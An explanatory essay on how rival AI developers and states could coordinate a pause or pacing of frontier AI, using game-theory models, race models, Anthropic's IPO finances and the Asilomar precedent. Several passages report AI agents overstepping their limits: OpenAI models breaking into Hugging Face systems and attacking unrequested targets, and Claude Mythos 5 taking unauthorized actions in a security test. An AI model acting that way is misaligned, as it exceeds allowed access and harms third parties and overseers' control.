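# How rivals could decide together to pause a technology, and why markets and states reward speed instead

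## What a collective decision to pause consists of

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, with a rule for when it ends. Scientists and governments have occasionally tried pausing a technology that seemed to be advancing faster than anyone could control it. In the 1970s, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, drew up rules for resuming them. Pausing is harder when the people doing the work are rivals. A company or government may believe that a technology is moving too fast and still continue, because it would lose ground to its rivals if it stopped alone. In a collective decision to pause, the rivals avoid this problem by stopping together or agreeing beforehand on when they will stop.

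Artificial intelligence is the main case in 2026. The parties that matter most are the governments of the United States and China and the frontier developers, which are the companies building AI models at or near the highest current capability (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others). The leaders of several of these companies now say publicly that they would like to go slower.

People use "pause" loosely in this debate, so it helps to distinguish it from related terms. Pacing means slowing development to a chosen rate without halting it. A moratorium is a pause declared by a public body or a treaty. A permanent ban stops the activity with no provision for restarting it. A delayed product release is the easiest of these to mistake for a pause, but it may not slow development at all. A company that withholds a finished model from customers for three months can still let its own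 researchers use it, including to help build the next one.

It also matters whether a party stops alone. A party makes a unilateral stop whatever the others do, while in a simultaneous stop all the parties that matter stop at the same time and under the same terms. Two AI companies made unilateral stops close together in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 in a British government security test. Each company was reacting to its own accidents, not taking part in a joint pause. Steven Adler,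 a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Companies also lose little by stopping for a few weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the usual fear about a longer pause, which is that a company that stops while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. If that company is well ahead, its pause probably does add some safety, because the most capable systems arrive somewhat later. This benefit lasts only until a rival catches up.

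### What a pause has to settle

Any collective pause needs answers to six questions: which activity stops, who must join, what triggers the stop, who decides, how the parties check compliance, and what ends it. The best-known proposal for pausing AI, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), left some of them open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published it on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and it eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

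The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a limit that nobody could measure. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that this did not mean all AI research, or products already on the market. It acknowledges that the phrase was vague and suggests a proxy, the total computation used in a training run. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) develops this idea into a "pause button", an arrangement for preventing training runs above an agreed limit.

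Computation can be counted in advance, which makes it easier to limit, but a limit doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty that would also restrict research contributing to frontier AI, with exemptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.) Restricting research closes this gap but makes compliance harder to check, because somebody has to establish what researchers are working on.

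The 2023 letter described who must join a pause only as "all key actors", which the institute took to mean a very small group. Plan A, a more recent scenario examined in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), has two parties, the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says the members would likely be every state that could house frontier development. A small group is easier to assemble, but each capable developer left out is a potential free rider, which benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

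The letter had no trigger, since the pause was to begin at once. In Plan A, the two governments agree in 2029 and pause only when AI reaches the level of top human experts, which the scenario puts in 2035. Agreeing early on a later stop is appealing because no party gives up anything on the day it signs. But somebody must later recognise that the moment has come, and rivals under pressure may disagree about it. The parties therefore also need to settle who decides, and a default rule for whether development continues or stops if the deciding body can't agree. The 2023 signatories left the decision to the labs, with a government moratorium as the fallback if the labs did not act quickly.

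They also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but gave no method for verifying it. Under Plan A, which is much more specific, each side declares its computing hardware, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training happens only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

Proposals differ most on how a pause should end. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause of "at least 6 months" set a minimum but no condition for ending it, and the institute conceded that the governance work it hoped for would take longer than that. Plan A sets a restart date of 2040. The superintelligence treaty instead sets conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend). The institute's second public statement, in September 2025, similarly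 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. This is formally a pause, but it would amount to a ban if that consensus never came.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends combining a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This is sensible insofar as nobody yet knows what good evidence of safety will look like, but states would have to accept limits before they know what will lift them.

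The answers also constrain one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even while everyone complies, so a party that cheats late in a pause can reach the level at which development was paused faster than one that cheats early. A longer pause therefore needs closer monitoring, eventually perhaps more than the parties will accept.

### Two games

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. The table shows A's score, then B's, for each outcome. Higher scores are better.

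| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines by two features: continuing beats stopping regardless of the other's choice, yet both parties prefer both stopping to both continuing.

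The game changes if a company that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the technology is dangerous enough to hurt its owner. If B stops, A now gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by continuing, so A prefers to stop. If B continues, A still prefers to continue, because it gets 1 rather than 0. This is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both stopping and both continuing, and in neither can one company gain by switching alone. When the players settle into the worse outcome, game theorists call it a coordination failure (Avramopoulos, 2016, *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*).

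If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, then stopping earns A 3*p* on average in either game.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. That is always exactly 1 more than stopping earns, even when A is certain that B will stop.
- In the assurance game, continuing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Stopping is better as soon as *p* exceeds one half.

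In the assurance game, anything that makes A more confident that B will pause, such as a public declaration, a visit from inspectors, or a visibly idle data center, can change A's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance achieves nothing, because a company that is certain its rival has stopped can get the payoff of 4 by continuing.

An assurance game may still be hard to solve. If continuing alone is worth 2.9 instead of 2, A needs to be about 91% sure that B will stop before stopping is the better choice. If continuing alone is still worth 2 but being the only one to stop is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 0, A needs to be about 86% sure. Two governments could both sincerely prefer a joint halt and still race, because neither can be that sure of the other.

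Getting out of a prisoner's dilemma takes something that changes the payoffs or ties the players' choices together. One such device is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only when named others have made the same promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does. Suppose A can credibly make this commitment. If B stops, A stops too and B gets 3. If B continues, A continues too and B gets 1. B can no longer get 4 by continuing while A stops, so B does better to stop. Anthropic made a conditional offer of its own in June 2026. Repeating the game can also help, since each side can punish cheating in later rounds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt, but an adjustment that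 solves the stag hunt may not solve the prisoner's dilemma. It is therefore safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma when it is unclear which game the rivals are in.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse arms competition between states in 1978, so there was never a standard choice for modelling rival powers, including those in the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would not want to build it if it were confident that its rival would hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a mathematical model of two firms and finds that the outcome depends on how hazardous it is to advance. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game. At high levels, only pacing is stable. Faster progress in safety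 research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

These results are about models, and people dispute the real hazard. Much of the argument over pausing AI is about the number in one cell of the table. Someone who sees advanced AI as a controllable source of power will write a 4 there, while someone who expects its owner to lose control of it will write a 2 or less. The rivals may also disagree with each other. If A's number is 2 and B's is 4, B continues whatever A does. A can work this out, so A continues too.

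### From the 2023 letter to pacing

No company paused in response to the 2023 letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead", but credited the letter with making fears about AI respectable and helping to prompt government action. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how a slowdown might happen.

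The organisers had in effect assumed an assurance game. They wrote in their FAQs that they believed the companies would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all labs would relieve that pressure. Even if they were right, the letter gave no lab much reason to expect that the others would stop. They may also have been wrong about what the companies wanted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time. He argued that the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. For anyone who held that view at the time, a joint stop was no better than a joint race, which fits neither game, so reassurance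 that the others would stop would not have helped.

By the summer of 2026, both the request and the people making it had changed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish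 common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game because each party's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours of its publication, according to Nolan.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The essay sets out a three-step plan.

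1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
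3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step covers agreements that vary widely in difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

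Amodei published at 10 a.m., and the endorsements came the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 on the need to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman also made a concrete promise that OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators. Otherwise, the three agreed only in principle and did not specify a rate, date or method of checking.

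Critics attacked that gap from different sides. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the plan was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the incumbents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that the company proposing the plan was winning the race. A company that accepted Sacks's dare would face the payoff for stopping alone, at least if it had to slow by much. Karpf's question about who decides would remain even if every company kept its word.

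None of this is support for a pause as defined above. Amodei wrote in the September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay also argued that democracies could slow down by no more than the lead American companies hold over Chinese ones, because otherwise projects that are not pacing would pull ahead. Amodei (2026) was blunter in November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The essay added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible. By November, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by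 at least six weeks.

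## Why companies gain from being first

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to stop. It had pledged to train a model only if it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recalls how Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change: stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The full argument behind that remark goes like this:

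1. The first company to reach a powerful new capability earns far more than the second.
2. A company that stops loses ground that it can't recover later.
3. Its rivals will not stop.
4. So stopping alone is irrational, even for a company that is worried about the technology.

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whether these fears give the company reason to stop depends on how much it would lose by stopping and how much that would reduce the risk. Simple models help with both questions.

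### Patent races

Since around 1980, economists have modelled contests like this as patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Each firm makes the discovery at some average rate, which it can raise by spending more on research. Its chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. If two firms would each take two years on average working alone, each has a 50% chance. If one doubles its rate and the other's stays the same, the first firm's chance rises to two-thirds and the other's falls to one-third.

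Part of what a firm gains from extra research therefore comes from reducing its rival's chance of winning. If both firms double their rates, each again has a 50% chance, but they have spent more, and the invention arrives after six months on average instead of a year. The earlier arrival may be good for customers, but it is bad if society needed the time to prepare.

In the same model, a temporary stop lowers a firm's chance of winning. Suppose one of the two firms stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate. There is a 61% chance that the rival finds nothing in that year, which leaves the two level again. The firm that stopped therefore wins about 30% of the time instead of 50%. A six-week stop lowers its chance only to about 47%. But if the invention is so close that each firm would need only three months on average, a six-week stop lowers it to about 32%. So a pause of the same length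 lowers a firm's chance more as the invention gets closer, which is also when pausing a dangerous technology might matter most.

This suggests that the claim about unrecoverable ground is too strong for short stops but plausible for long ones. The patent-race model is crude, though. It understates the harm of stopping because past research gives a firm no head start in it, whereas an AI company that stopped for a year would resume with older models and tools. It also overstates the harm of losing, because the loser of a patent race gets nothing, while a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it.

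### What a lone stop costs and buys

This version of the year-long stop example includes a risk of disaster. The prize is worth 100, and a disaster would cost each firm 200. If both race, the risk of disaster is 10%. If one firm stops, the risk falls only to 9%, because the other carries on. If both stop and use the time for safety work, it falls to 5%, and the delay costs each firm 3.

| Change for the firm, compared with both racing | It stops alone | Both stop |
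|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings | −20 | 0 |
| Lower risk of disaster | +2 | +10 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | −3 |
| **Net** | **−18** | **+7** |

If the firm stops alone, its chance of winning a prize of 100 falls by 20 percentage points and its chance of suffering a loss of 200 falls by one point, so on average it is worse off by 18. If all firms stop together, its chance of winning stays the same and its chance of the loss falls by five points, so on average it is better off by 10. A firm can therefore rationally refuse to stop alone and still sincerely want everyone to stop.

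But a firm would do even better if only its rival stopped. Its chance of winning would rise to 70%, and with the slightly lower risk it would gain 22, compared with 7 if both stopped. With these numbers, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A larger disaster changes a firm's best choice. If everything else stays the same and a disaster would cost the firm more than 575, it would rather join a stop than keep going while others stop, and the situation becomes an assurance game. Above 2,000, or 20 times the prize, the firm does better to stop even if no one else does. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however many other people a disaster harms, so a company that looks only at its finances is unlikely to count a loss that large. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction will easily put the loss above 2,000.

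For that person, the argument depends on whether one company stopping alone lowers the risk at all. Kaplan's remark implies that it doesn't. Stopping alone could even raise the risk, if the rival that takes the lead is more careless. But if it does cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it is hard to call irrational, except from the point of view of the firm's owners.

The claim that rivals won't stop is also less certain than it looks, because each company is predicting the behaviour of others who are making the same prediction. Staff across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials. Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show that anyone would follow a company that stopped first. But they make it harder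 to assume that every rival would refuse to stop if the others accepted the same terms.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the temptation to cut corners on safety, which patent-race models leave out. In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

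A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

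*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams and the enmity between them grow. It rises when teams differ more in capability (a higher μ), because skimping on precautions then rarely decides who wins.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. A leader that is far ahead can afford every precaution, while one with a rival close behind can't. Setting μ = 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

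| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility usually raise the risk, and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge. The safest case is always the one in which teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, but the other patterns have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. And if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak, risk-taking team is then less likely to win.

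Frontier developers are probably closest to the right-hand column. They can try one another's released models, and by Amodei's account the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the paper's model, the leader cuts precautions when its lead is narrow and everyone can see it. But the model assumes that the race has a single finish line and that no team can stop, and the paper tests none of this against data, so the percentages are not forecasts.

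Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and sharing discoveries. They add that teams on good terms could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. They acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret, which they found makes a race less dangerous, also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Investors, contracts and staff

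Both models represent the reward for being first as one number. In practice, a company's investors, suppliers and employees share that reward, and each group has something to lose when training stops.

Anthropic and OpenAI also competed to go public first. Anthropic filed its first papers for an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought that going first could be decisive because investors might not want two big AI offerings at once. Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on November 19. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes the IPO as the largest on record. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the proceeds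 at $81.3 billion and cites critics who expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety.

Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to stop it from slowing down. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. So investors probably couldn't remove Amodei for slowing down. They could still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the staff's wealth.

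Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing through 2045, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

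In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A complete halt to development would therefore idle about four-fifths of the computing it was paying for, unless the company found other uses for the machines. It could afford this for a while, but a stop of several years would be harder to afford. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, nearly twice the year's commitments.

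About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares when trading began, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is roughly $44 million each, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Holdings vary widely, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Employees who dislike a pause can also take their knowledge to a rival that is still training models.

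Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It has asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Owning shares doesn't determine people's opinions, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show. But they asked for an international effort, in which their company would lose much less ground to rivals than if it stopped alone.

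### Anthropic's six-week delay

Eleven days after its IPO, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January without waiting for anyone else. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The delay could grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

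The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay itself will achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay covers one training run, so the company's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models, and apply what they learn when the run starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower.

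The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, by Nolan's account. The week before, they had dipped below the offer price of $83 (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The rise does not fit the view that markets always reward speed. However, Amodei published proposals for industry-wide rules at the same time, and investors may have liked those, or may have agreed with Lifland that the delay would barely matter. The episode shows that a company can make a small stop alone without investors punishing it, but it is poor evidence about a stop long enough to change who wins.

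### The scientists who stopped

Biologists managed a broader pause in 1974. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant-DNA experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people. It also asked for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

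As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause, which lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume under physical and biological containment matched to its risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

The signatories had rivals too, and being first to publish mattered a great deal to them. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the basic technique and were well placed to exploit it. But they had little money to lose by pausing, because no company was selling a product made by gene splicing. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique, only in 1976. Some people did see the commercial potential early, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the method in November 1974, during the pause.

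Asilomar fits the idea that a pause works if it comes before companies have a lot of money at stake, but it can't establish it, because other conditions also made that pause easier. The field was small, public agencies paid for much of the research and could withdraw their grants, and scientists had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime. An AI company today has staff who hold billions of dollars in shares, it must pay suppliers for decades, and no public funder can tell it to wait.

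### Do the first really win?

Many companies have entered a market late and won it. Google came after other search engines, and Facebook came after other social networks. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also came late. OpenAI had the first hit product in ChatGPT, but by June 2026 Anthropic had passed it to become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. This should have been very difficult if the reward for being first were as large as people who make this argument assume.

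Fast followers can succeed, but they still have to keep developing the technology. Their success is a reason to worry less about being a few months behind, so it supports pacing development more than stopping it. Being first may also come to matter more in AI than it did in search engines. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, a small lead could grow by itself. Anthropic's plans appear to rely on this. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Nobody has yet seen a lead grow this way until rivals couldn't catch up, but executives who expect it will act as though the reward for being first is enormous.

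Caution may also bring commercial rewards. In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", a company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is one chief executive's account of hiring, and it concerns practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind. A long stop would set a company back much further, and a reputation for safety would have to attract a great many engineers to make up for the loss.

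Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety, and that it could set an example from second place. The usual defence is that someone careless would otherwise lead. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with hypothetical odds. If things go well 80% of the time when your company moves quickly and 60% of the time when a rival does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe it is the one with the 80% chance, and if they all believe this, they all keep going.

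### The charge of self-interest

When the leading company proposes that everyone slow down, people will question its motives. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that the pacing proposals all favour Anthropic, for example by making its rivals adopt tests it already runs.

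Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the safety motive for slowing down is real, and points out that slower progress would also solve several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading labs. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company might welcome a slowdown that let it cut spending without falling behind its rivals.

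These critics may well be right about the incentives, but a proposal can benefit its author and still reduce the risk. In the worked example, each firm gains 7 from a joint stop, so no firm has to be unselfish to want one. A better check is whether the proposer would give something up, such as by accepting outside inspection that it can't revoke. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is a real sacrifice, though a modest one for a company of Anthropic's size.

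A more practical reason for rivals to be suspicious is that a joint stop can freeze their ranking along with the technology. Suppose one of the two firms in the example expects its chance of winning to rise from 50% to 60% over the coming year, and a joint stop would permanently deny it that improvement. It would lose 10 in expected winnings, which would turn its gain of 7 from the stop into a loss of 3. A company that expects to overtake the leader may therefore reject a pause that the leader sincerely wants, even if both agree about the danger.

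## Why states fear stopping first

A government has more to fear from falling behind than a company does. A rival that pulls ahead could break into its networks or disable its weapons, and the government has no court or police force to turn to. So it builds up its own strength, which worries the rival and provokes a response that leaves both countries worse off. This is called the security dilemma. Jervis, who wrote the classic article on it in 1978, thought it was most severe when attackers have an advantage over defenders and preparations for attack look the same as preparations for defence.

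In AI, the two kinds of preparation look much the same. A data center can train a model that designs drugs or one that finds security flaws in another country's computer systems, and often one model can do both. Governments also want AI for ordinary economic reasons, so a country may keep developing it without any hostile intent, but its rival sees only the data centers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

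Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Some fear that it could locate an enemy's missile submarines or make it possible to intercept every incoming missile, either of which would undermine nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

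*Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead, and that its researchers have become so secretive that nobody in Washington knows how large the real lead is. American officials would hardly accept Chinese assurances on trust in that situation, which is roughly the one Chinese officials face now.

### The case for racing

The argument that a country should race instead of stopping has four premises:

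1. A lead in AI gives decisive power.
2. A rival's lead would be worse than the dangers of haste.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. Your own side can win.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, and warns that authoritarian governments could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. He also argued that both sides neglect safety in a tight race, while a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to take precautions when the danger is greatest. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which only a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race.

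The idea has support in both American parties and parts of the industry. Lawfare quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and copying American models.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that, judged by national self-interest alone, racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

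### What a lead would be worth

"Decisive power" here means enough advantage to dominate the world. Very advanced AI might give a country that much power over rivals that still have today's AI, but not over rivals that are only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be at capability level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. A lead that large is hard to build. Spies can steal a finished model, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced states. A government about to lose everything might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Wars also still require manufacturing large numbers of drones and other weapons.

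Proponents of racing can reply that self-improving AI would turn a few months' lead into a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would be more likely to lose control of such a fast process, and that no country would have the advantage if they did. Both points are stronger now than in 2025, because AI does more of the research on its successors. Neither will reassure a government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first and stay in control of it.

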